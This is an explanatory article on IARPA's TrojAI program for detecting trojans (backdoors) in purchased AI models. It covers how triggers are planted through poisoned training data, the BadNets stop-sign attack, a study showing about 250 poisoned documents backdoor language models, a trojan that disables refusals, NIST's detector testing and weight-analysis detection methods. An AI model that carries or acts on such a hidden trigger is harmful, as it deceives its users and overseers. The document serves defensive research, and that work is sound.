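# IARPA's TrojAI program and trojan detection as an acceptance test for purchased AI models

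## What is a trojaned model, and why would a buyer test for one?

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It paid teams to write detectors, programs that take a finished AI model and return the probability that somebody has planted hidden behavior in it. This behavior, called a trojan or, in much of the research literature, a backdoor, stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the model's input. An agency that buys models could run a detector before accepting delivery, much as it might scan purchased software for viruses. It is still an open question whether the detectors are accurate enough to decide whether to accept a model.

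### A stop sign with a yellow square

The usual example is a classifier for traffic signs. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) uses it in inviting researchers to apply to the program. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one a speed-limit sign. A self-driving car that relies on the resulting classifier stops at ordinary stop signs but drives through one that has a yellow sticky note on it.

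The attack was more than a thought experiment by then. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced trojans in image classifiers, had built the classifier. They started from a standard detection network and 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Trained honestly, the network classified 90.0% of test signs correctly. The researchers then made copies of training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained again. The new network classified 89.3% of ordinary signs correctly, and it labeled 90.3% of the stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

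Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs that contain no trigger, here 89.3%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan produces its intended effect, here 90.3%. The attacker wants both to be high, so that the trojan works reliably and the model otherwise performs well enough to avoid suspicion.

### Why an accuracy test misses it

Gu and colleagues describe a careful customer who keeps a private set of labeled examples, the validation set, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches a target, $\mathcal{A}(F, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$. None of her pictures has a yellow square on it, so the test measures only clean accuracy. An attacker's model can pass it even if the attacker hasn't seen her examples.

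The trojan lowered average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, a gap that a customer could notice only by comparing the network with an untrojaned one. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. A customer with both networks might ask about the speed-limit signs, but one with only the trojaned network would see a classifier that is somewhat weaker on one class than on the others, as many untrojaned classifiers are. In one of the attacks on handwritten-digit recognition, the trojaned network made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the untrojaned one (0.48% against 0.50%).

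To test for triggers directly, the buyer would have to guess the trigger. In the first stage of TrojAI, the organizers allowed any single-colored polygon with up to 12 sides, covering between 2% and 25% of the object, at a location they did not disclose. They meant this to allow too many possible triggers for exhaustive search, which they also ruled out of scope. An attacker also has good reason to choose a rare trigger, because one that turns up in test data or normal use sets off the trojan at the wrong moment and raises suspicion. The trigger does not have to be an artificial object, though. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, describes a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a trojan that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

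The definition of a trojan creates a further difficulty. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, defines a trojan as a backdoor that causes a network to behave in a specific way when a specific trigger appears. The report notes that if a network keeps misclassifying one category, an inspector may be unable to tell whether an attacker planted the error or the supplier trained the network badly. Adversarial examples, which are inputs designed after training to exploit errors the network already has, make this harder, because a patch that fools a network without a trojan can look just like a trigger. These cases differ in how the error arose, which the inspector has no way to see. According to the report, this made false alarms a major issue throughout the program.

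### What is inside the model

The buyer does have the model, which is mostly a very long list of numbers. A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, or in symbols $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The last layer gives a probability for each class.

Training sets a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss is, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With the weights held fixed, one can use the same calculus to compute how a small change in each pixel of the input would alter the network's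 answer. Reese and colleagues note that this works for images but not directly for language models, whose input consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) that can't be changed by a small amount. Several kinds of detector depend on gradients with respect to the input.

Ordinary training is enough for poisoned data to take effect. The training procedure cannot distinguish a malicious label from a legitimate one, so it produces weights that fit the yellow-square pictures along with everything else. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in one digit classifier responded specifically to the trigger. In a traffic-sign network, they found three groups of neurons near the end that became active only when the trigger was present.

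A trojan leaves a trace in the weights, so it is reasonable to try scanning a model for one. But Gu and colleagues found the trace by comparing the model's activity on images with and without the trigger, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

### The buyer's position

TrojAI assumed that a third party develops the model and the customer's procurement office has to validate it on arrival. The detector may use what a customer who commissioned or bought a model would plausibly have: the architecture, the weights, the source code, and perhaps a few examples of valid input. The customer does not receive an example of a triggered input. The U.S. Army Research Office also excluded methods that inspect the training data or training logs, or that compare the model with a known good copy.

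These restrictions had practical reasons. The obvious defenses are to secure the training data and protect the finished model, but modern datasets can contain a billion items gathered from many sources, and nobody can clean or monitor them all. And the customer may not have trained the model. The announcement describes vendors and public model repositories that might be "malicious, compromised or incompetent", and it treats the supply chain as beyond the customer's control, which leaves only the model itself to inspect.

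This setup gives the buyer an important advantage, which is access to the model's weights. A customer who rents access to a model over the internet never receives the weights, so they couldn't use most of what TrojAI developed.

Many customers download a public model and adapt it to their own task, which is called transfer learning. This does not reliably remove a trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The adapted network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean US one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network adapted from the clean one. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3%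 on ordinary ones. This effect is less targeted than making a network misread a stop sign as one chosen sign, but a customer can inherit it without having been careless.

### How a trojan gets in

The simplest way for a trojan to get into a model is through the supplier, which is the route in the original paper. A malicious trainer controls the data, the labels and the training settings, and can also write the weights by hand.

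An insider at an honest supplier has much of the same access and could use it without the employer's knowledge. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Most of their other insider cases concern stolen trade secrets, so they are better evidence that insiders can reach the models than that insiders plant trojans.

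An attacker can also tamper with a good model after training, while it is in a vendor's storage or on its way to the customer. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers published an altered model under a name that users might mistake for a legitimate one. The security firm Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, that let Wiz's researchers access other customers' models.

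An attacker can also tamper with the training data. Developers assemble large training sets from the open web, and the images in some collections are hosted on many different domains. When one of those domains expires, an attacker can buy it and serve any content to the next developer who downloads that part of the collection. Nearly all the evidence for these attacks comes from researchers' demonstrations, and Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden trigger in the wild.

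### How little poison it takes

In October 2025, a group from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against researchers' assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data to plant a trojan. That assumption had made poisoning the data look hard for large models, because even 0.1% of hundreds of billions of tokens is hundreds of millions of tokens.

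Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes from scratch: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights and offsets). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

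Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred tokens of random gibberish. The trojan was supposed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how improbable each token is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

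The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, and with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Their share was about twenty times higher for the smallest model, which nevertheless showed the weakest effect of the four, though still well past the threshold.

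The same pattern held for other trojans. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The attack's success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their proportion in the training data. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger words were present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. Developers often buy such fine-tuning data from outside contractors, which gives an attacker another opportunity to insert poisoned examples.

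These experiments differ from a trojaned commercial product in several ways. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Anthropic cautions in its summary of the work that the result may not extend to larger models or to more harmful behavior. An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers the harder part. Most important for a buyer, the models in the main experiment had gone through only the first phase of training. Companies then train their models further to be helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trojan would survive that. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, its attack success rate slowly declined. However, they cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish trojans survived helpfulness and safety training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

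Even with those gaps, the study weakens the case for trusting a model because its supplier is honest. Almost anyone can publish a few hundred web pages. If some of them end up in the training data, an honest company can unknowingly deliver a trojaned model, and vetting the company will not reveal the trojan.

### The program

IARPA announced TrojAI in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). It held a proposers' day for prospective applicants on 26 February 2019 and issued the solicitation jointly with the Army Research Office on 2 May. Work began in 2020. The organizers had planned a two-year program mainly on image classifiers, with audio and text as possible later stages.

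In 2022 IARPA expanded the program beyond that plan, adding a second phase that covered more kinds of model and the repair of models known or suspected to contain trojans. It added large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Kristopher Reese, by then the program manager, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that models were relatively easy to trojan and that detection could be harder, especially in larger models. The last rounds of testing date from late 2024, and the final report is dated 23 January 2026.

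Four organizations led the research teams: the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton, and the research institute SRI International. Groups at Purdue, Indiana University, the University of California San Diego, Boston University and several other universities worked with them. Separate teams from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories built the test models and analyzed the detectors' results. NIST also ran the computers that tested the detectors on models the detectors' developers had never seen, and it posted the scores on a public leaderboard that was also open to outside researchers.

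## How did TrojAI test the detectors?

TrojAI tested the detectors without their developers on hand to help, as a procurement office would have to run them. NIST withheld the test models while a round was in progress, and the research teams sent NIST their detection programs. Reese and colleagues note that researchers could have examined each model by hand if NIST had sent the models out, but the aim was fully automated detection.

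### From upload to score

A team packaged its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it depends on. The team put the file on Google Drive and shared it with NIST, whose server checked for new submissions about every ten minutes. When a machine was free, the server copied the container into a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one running it) and cut the network connection.

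NIST needed this isolation partly because it was running outsiders' unchecked code on government hardware. It also had to keep the test models secret, and a detector with internet access could have sent copies to its developers. According to NIST's *Submission*, the instructions for teams, the server suppressed the detector's log messages during official runs in case they contained information about the test models.

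The server then started the detector once for each test model. From Round 9 on, the detector received the model file, the round's public training set (a collection of similar models, each labeled as trojaned or not) and usually a few examples of ordinary input. The specification for Round 10 added the clean data into which the testers had inserted the triggers. This was generous, since a buyer may well have neither the clean training data nor a labeled collection of similar models.

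The detector had to output the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model contained a trojan. If it gave no readable answer or ran out of time, NIST entered 0.5. The time limits varied. NIST's *System Architecture* gives 36 hours for a whole submission, while its *image-classification-sep2022*, the page for Round 11, gives 15 minutes per model. The server then compared the probabilities with the correct answers and posted the team's scores on the leaderboard. It also sent the team a private file of correct and incorrect calls at every cutoff from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. The public leaderboard did not show those numbers, which a buyer would want when choosing a cutoff.

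Research code tends to break when its author isn't there to supervise it, so NIST also ran a practice queue with a 30-minute limit. In Round 11 this queue used ten models from the public training set. From Round 9 NIST required each container to include a mode that relearned its settings from a new set of labeled models. NIST hoped that users would eventually only have to supply examples of the kind of model they wanted to check, though it did not expect the detectors of the time to do this reliably.

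### Training, test and holdout sets

For most rounds the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors on it. They kept the test and holdout sets secret, and used the test set for the official scores. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so a team could keep whichever changes improved its score and, after enough attempts, have a detector fitted to test models it had never seen. The testers kept the holdout set because such a detector would probably do worse on it.

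The two detection rounds on large language models and the 2023 round on question answering had no holdout set, so their scores lack that protection against overfitting.

The training sets became much smaller over time. Round 1 had 1,000 training models, Round 5 had 1,656, and Round 6, which covered the same task a month later, had 48. The two detection rounds on large language models had 12 and 11. Reese and colleagues explain that the program did this deliberately. With a thousand labeled examples, a team can build a detector that recognizes the peculiarities of one collection of models. The organizers wanted general methods that could adjust to a new kind of model from very few examples, which is closer to a real user's situation.

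In some cases, they write, the testers released only one clean and one trojaned model. But in their list of datasets, the only training set of that size belongs to a round on mitigation, which means weakening a trojan rather than detecting it. The number of training models also didn't fall steadily, because the first round on botnet traffic came with 48 and the second, a month later, with 384.

### The rounds

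Over the whole program, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The weights take up 3,259 gigabytes. The models ranged in size from networks of a few layers that classified files or steered a simulated agent to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| Domain | Round and dataset, with number of test models | All models, including training and holdout |
|---|---|---|
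| Image classification | 1 jun2020 (100); 2 aug2020 (144); 3 dec2020 (288); 4 feb2021 (288); 11 sep2022 (216) | 6,479 |
| Object detection | 10 aug2022 (144); 13 feb2023 (185) | 918 |
| Language models for single tasks | 5 sentiment-classification-mar2021 (504); 6 sentiment-classification-apr2021 (480); 7 named-entity-recognition-may2021 (384); 8 question-answering-sep2021 (360); 9 nlp-summary-jan2022 (420); 15 question-answering-aug2023 (240) | 6,882 |
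| Large language models | 20 llm-pretrain-apr2024 (12); 26 llm-instruct-oct2024 (136) | 171 |
| Reinforcement learning | 14 rl-lavaworld-jul2023 (238); 16 rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 (296); 23 rl-colorful-memory-sep2024 (48); 24 rl-safetygymnasium-oct2024 (80) | 1,912 |
| Malware and other cybersecurity | 12 cyber-pdf-dec2022 (120); 17 cyber-apk-nov2023 (120); 18 cyber-network-c2-feb2024 (48); 19 cyber-network-c2-mar2024 (48); 22 cyber-pe-aug2024 (462); 27 cyber-git-dec2024 (60) | 2,568 |

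The round numbers follow the order of the datasets in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, which lists Round 10 under July 2022 rather than August. Rounds 21 and 25 tested mitigation and account for the remaining 334 models.

The testers trained each model from random starting weights when they could, so that no two models in a round were close copies. For object detection and large language models, they fine-tuned public models instead, which generally makes a trojan easier to find.

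### The triggers

Most triggers in the image rounds were colored polygons, which the testers pasted onto a traffic sign or onto the street scene behind it. An any-class trigger makes the network give the same wrong answer whatever sign it appears on. A class-conditional trigger works on only one class, for example by making the network label class 2 signs as class 3. To teach a network this restriction, the testers also pasted the polygon onto signs of other classes in the training data and left those labels correct.

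In some models, triggers worked only under further conditions. A trigger might work only in the bottom left of the sign, or only if the polygon was red. In Round 11, it could also depend on the polygon's surface texture. One model could have up to four triggers. A detector that searches for a trigger by trying patches may have to get the class, position and color right at the same time.

Some triggers were color filters rather than patches. The testers applied a filter, such as a sepia tone, to the whole image and called it an Instagram trigger. Many detectors look for a small region of the image that changes the network's output, but a filter has no such region.

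The object-detection networks draw a box around each object they recognize, so the testers could cause more kinds of errors. A trigger could make a box disappear, add one where there was nothing, or shift one off its target. In one example, the network misses the zebra that carries the trigger but detects all the other zebras in the picture.

For text, the testers inserted words or short phrases as triggers. Random words made precise triggers but were easy to notice. Common idioms were easier to overlook, but an innocent user might type one and set off the trojan by accident. The first large language models had an unintended weakness, because they had seen their trigger phrases so often during training that they would complete one when given only its beginning. Given "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could exploit this without learning what the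 trojan did, so the testers changed how they built the trojans. Later models still had a fixed phrase as the trigger, but the response varied with the question. One trojan made the model answer correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the user's question.

In the reinforcement-learning rounds, the trigger was something in the agent's surroundings or sensor readings, such as a cross of lava squares. In most of the cybersecurity rounds, the trigger was a particular combination of values in a file or network traffic, which the testers chose so that the altered file or packet remained valid.

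### What the tests left out

Every trojan in the program was in the weights. An attacker can also hide malicious behavior in a network's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. Reese and colleagues left such attacks out because a buyer can compare the architecture with the published design and ask the supplier to justify any difference. That is reasonable for a standard network, but the buyer has to make the comparison separately, and a supplier's private design may have no published version to compare it with.

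TrojAI also excluded human inspection and screening the training data for poison. A real buyer can have an expert study a suspicious model for a week, and the TrojAI scores do not show what that expert would find. The image rounds included filters as triggers, but the text rounds had no equivalent, such as the style of a whole passage.

### Errors that look like trojans

Adversarial examples and poor accuracy on one class can each make a clean model look trojaned and cause a false alarm. Adversarial patterns that work on many images look especially like triggers.

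The testers tried to keep both problems out of the models. They set a minimum accuracy, so that a wrong answer was less likely to come from ordinary poor performance. They also made the networks as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. The usual method is adversarial training, which shows the network such examples during training along with the correct answers. Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the program, told participants that in Round 3 the testers varied the settings of this training from model to model to learn how it affected detection.

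Reese and colleagues count 28,235 models that the program held back, more than it released. Many were spares, but others fell short of the standard for accuracy or attack success rate, according to the catalog entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

This work did not solve the problem, and the teams had to write filters to remove the remaining false alarms, which were often ordinary misclassifications.

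This selection also means that leaderboard scores may not show how well a detector would work on purchased models, which nobody has screened in this way. A detector might raise more false alarms on a less accurate network, or on one whose supplier did no adversarial training. And since the testers rejected trojans that worked too rarely, the scores mostly measure how well detectors find trojans that worked well.

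### Cross-entropy and AUC

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector assigns probability $p$ to a model being trojaned, its loss on that model is $-\ln p$ if the model is trojaned and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is clean. The score is the average loss over all the models, and lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the probabilities a detector assigns. It is the share of all possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which the detector gave the trojaned model the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Here are three invented detectors and the probabilities they assigned to the same five models.

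| Model | Truth | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | trojaned | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | trojaned | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| C | trojaned | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| D | clean | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| E | clean | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| AUC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy | | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.89 |

Three trojaned and two clean models make six pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. Detectors 1 and 2 put the models in the same order and get five pairs right. Their only error is ranking C, which is trojaned, below D, which is clean, so both have an AUC of 5/6. But Detector 2 gives C a near-zero probability of being trojaned. The resulting loss of 4.6 on C is enough to make its average loss worse than that of a detector that always outputs 0.5. Detector 3 orders the models perfectly, but its cross-entropy is poor because it gives low probabilities to trojaned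 models.

Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were often on the right side of 0.5, but their probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the detectors were right. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and learned to clip them, for example to between 0.05 and 0.95, so that one confident mistake could not ruin the average. These adjustments did not help the detectors find more trojans. The program eventually made AUC its main measure, to reward detectors for telling trojaned models from clean ones.

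The change suited a research contest, but a buyer still needs a cutoff. Although Detector 3 has a perfect AUC, a buyer who used it and rejected every model scoring 0.5 or above would accept all three trojaned models. The right cutoff for that detector is between 0.20 and 0.22, and the buyer could find it only by testing the detector on models already known to be clean or trojaned.

AUC is also coarse when the test set is small. The first round on large language models had 12 test models. If six were trojaned, there were 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and each pair that a detector ranked in the wrong order lowered its AUC by almost 0.03.

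### Was there a target?

Before the program began, IARPA sought detectors that could scan about 1,000 models a day without human help and meet accuracy standards that would rise in stages, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA looks to industry for help identifying tampering with AI systems*. Round 11 allowed 15 minutes per model, so a detector that used all of that time would scan 96 models a day on one machine.

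For Round 1, NIST set a target cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score of a detector that always outputs 0.5. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that five containers from four teams reached it on the test set. NIST then ran all five on the 100 holdout models. Three still met the target, with cross-entropies of 0.22, 0.23 and 0.28 and AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97. The other two had cross-entropies of 0.40 and 0.41, each with an AUC of about 0.89.

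NIST concluded that the teams as a group had not overfitted to the test set. But with a sample of 100 models, the 95% margins of error for individual detectors ran from 0.08 to 0.13, so only the two best containers, both from the same team, were clearly below the target. NIST also cautions in its *Results* that a leaderboard score measures a detector's performance on one dataset, not its general quality.

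## How can a detector find a trojan from the weights alone?

The simplest TrojAI detectors never run the suspect model. They use weight analysis, which looks for patterns in the weights that are more common in trojaned models than in clean ones. It needs no example inputs and works in much the same way whether the model classifies images or flags malware. Most versions need a collection of similar models, already labeled as clean or trojaned, to learn the patterns from.

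### From weights to a probability

Reese and colleagues describe a typical detector of this kind, which the team at the International Computer Science Institute built. A program first computes summary numbers, called features, for the layers of every model in the labeled collection. A classifier, such as a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), then learns which combinations of features go with trojans. To check a new model, the program computes the same features, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model has a trojan.

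Some features are as plain as the smallest, largest and average weight in a layer, or a histogram of how many weights fall into each range. Others treat the layer's weights as a matrix $A$ with entries $a_{ij}$. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights:

$$\|A\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}$$

A trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so one might expect some of its layers to have unusually large norms.

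The stable rank measures how evenly a layer spreads its strength. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are those amounts:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A layer whose four singular values are all 3 has a stable rank of 4. If a trojan doubles the layer's response in the direction that the trigger excites, the singular values become 6, 3, 3 and 3. The stable rank drops to 1.75, while the Frobenius norm rises only from 6 to 7.9. A low stable rank could therefore reveal a layer that responds mainly to one pattern, although training without a trojan can also produce such a layer.

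The expectation about norms was wrong, at least for one set of models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the average Frobenius norms of clean and trojaned ResNets, a common type of image network, from Round 11. The two groups overlapped so much that the average norm was no better than chance at telling them apart. But a random forest given the norm of each block of weights separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly. The norms evidently contained some information about trojans, though the researchers had no good explanation of why.

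Features take little compute to extract. Over seven rounds, the institute's pipeline took between 540 seconds for the botnet-traffic round and 123,545 seconds (about 34 hours) for the object-detection round. If those totals cover the test sets, they come to about 11 seconds and 11 minutes per model. The object-detection round took so long because the pipeline extracted many features and computed singular values for a large number of weight matrices. The pipeline's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99, and its cross-entropy varied widely because it occasionally assigned a high probability to the wrong answer.

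### The linear method

Huster and colleagues, three of whom worked at Peraton, also tried skipping the summaries and using the weights themselves as features. They wanted to know whether a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, could tell clean from trojaned models. The method has five steps:

1. Flatten the model by writing all its weights in one long list, in a fixed order. Weight number 5,012 then sits in the same place in every model with the same architecture.
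2. If the models all started from the same public model, subtract that model's weights. What remains is the change that fine-tuning made. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation to put the models on a common scale.
3. Train a small classifier on each block and keep the 25 blocks that work best on held-out models. Otherwise a word table with 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative layer with 64.
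4. Take each remaining weight by itself and calculate how well its value separates the labeled models. The score is $\sigma_k = |\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5|$, so a weight that is always higher in trojaned models scores 0.5, as does one that is always lower. A useless weight scores about 0. Keep the top 1,000.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 values, $x$. It calculates the probability of a trojan as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to give a low cross-entropy on the labeled models.

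Subtracting the same numbers from every model can't by itself make two groups separable, because it shifts every model by the same amount. The subtraction helped when combined with the rescaling in step 2. On the 2023 question-answering round, leaving out the reference model lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.90.

Step 4 can easily pick up coincidences. Suppose a network has ten million weights that vary independently and have nothing to do with trojans. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned models to learn from, the best-scoring of those weights would still have an AUC of about 0.9 by chance. The only protection is to have enough labeled models that an unrelated weight is unlikely to score that high.

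Even so, the same method reached an AUC of at least 0.89 in five of the six leaderboard rounds that Huster and colleagues report, without being tailored to each round. It failed in the sixth, Round 13, with an AUC of 0.52. That round's test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution.

### Reordered neurons

The neurons in a layer have no natural order, which is a problem for the linear method because it assumes that weight number 5,012 does a similar job in every model. For example, a layer might have one neuron that responds to red and another that responds to edges. Swapping them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the flattened list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons has more than $10^{157}$ possible orders, and training from random starting weights is as likely to produce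 one as another, so the detector ends up comparing unrelated weights. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker could also shuffle the neurons on purpose.

Shuffling doesn't change means, norms or singular values, so it doesn't affect detectors that use only those. For the linear method, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each block from smallest to largest, which keeps every value but discards its original position. The first number in the list is always the block's smallest weight, and the middle one is its median.

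They tried this on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic competition whose organizers trained the networks from random starting weights. They also tried it on the image classifiers from Round 11, which they describe as fine-tuned from public models.

| Networks | Architecture | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge, MNIST (handwritten digits) | small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
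| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, German traffic signs | vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI Round 11 | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI Round 11 | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI Round 11 | vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the method work on three of the four sets of networks trained from scratch but worsened its results on all three fine-tuned sets. Huster and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models inherit a common arrangement from their source, so sorting destroys useful information. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the unsorted method was also perfect on the CIFAR-100 networks and on the first reinforcement-learning round, whose agents started from random weights. A buyer would have to try both versions on labeled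 models.

Sorting may also help a detector find trojans with triggers it wasn't trained on. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. They trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 with sorting and from 0.45 to 0.63 without it. The architecture and pictures stayed the same, so the test involved a much smaller change than a buyer might face.

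SRI International's team designed classifiers whose output can't depend on the order of the neurons. On small networks that detect malicious PDF files, a version that read the raw weights had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that read histograms. But the raw-weight version needed so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. SRI's designs also often scored below the leaders.

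### Why fine-tuned models are easier to check

Two networks trained from different random starting weights can end up with very different weights even if they do the same job equally well. The trojan's effect is then hard to find because it is small compared with the other differences. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its source, so subtracting the source's weights removes most of what is unrelated to the trojan. This is one reason the testers trained models from scratch when they could.

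Some developers now publish only their changes to a language model, in a small add-on file called a LoRA adapter. The file contains pairs of matrices $A$ and $B$, and the user adds each product $BA$ to the model's existing weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and trojaned adapters that the detector had not seen in training, for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, for adapters to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using simple statistics of the size of $BA$ in 196 parts of the network. The average norm, also a measure of size, had been useless on the Round 11 ResNets. It probably helps that an adapter contains only the change. However, a perfect score on one small model is limited evidence, and the first paper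 leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

The buyer must know which public model the supplier started from and have an untampered copy of it. If the trojan was already in the public model, subtracting that model's weights removes most of the evidence.

### Why larger models are harder

Reese and colleagues find that weight analysis becomes less accurate as models grow, though they plot this for only one dataset and one type of trigger. They explain that a small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a trojan has to make conspicuous changes to a few of them. A large network has spare capacity and can spread the same trojan over many tiny changes. If this explanation is right, trojans should be hardest to detect in a large network trained on an easy task.

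They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the plot. Larger models also produce more features, and a classifier with more features needs more labeled models to avoid learning coincidences. Trojans may also be easier to detect in some architectures than in others, regardless of size. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Round 9, where question-answering trojans were easier to find in the simpler language models, Electra and DistilBERT, than in RoBERTa. These models differ in both size and architecture, so that comparison can't separate the two effects either.

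Other work in the program measured spare capacity more directly. Each neuron in a layer can be on or off, and the researchers counted how many of the possible on-off patterns a network used. They expected a trojan to use up some of the spare patterns. They first tested toy networks that sorted colored dots into two classes, with six hidden layers of eight neurons. The measurements mostly shifted as expected, although the shift was faint for dots arranged in spirals. In image networks with 101 layers, those with a color-filter trigger used fewer patterns in some early layers, apparently because the filter left fewer distinct colors to process. These experiments did not measure how detection accuracy changes with capacity, and they required running data through the model. For the large image networks, measuring one model with 2,500 pictures took 24 minutes on average and up to 140.6 gigabytes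 of memory.

Huster and colleagues suggest defending against trojans by using a network no larger than the task requires, which a buyer could specify in an order. They had not tested this defense. It would suit a traffic-sign classifier better than a general-purpose language model, whose buyer wants the extra capacity.

### What the buyer has to supply

The linear method generally needs about 50 labeled models with the same architecture as the suspect model. Round 9 had only 210 training models for nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each, and many of the resulting detectors did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training data, all nine detectors reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout set, with an average of 0.77.

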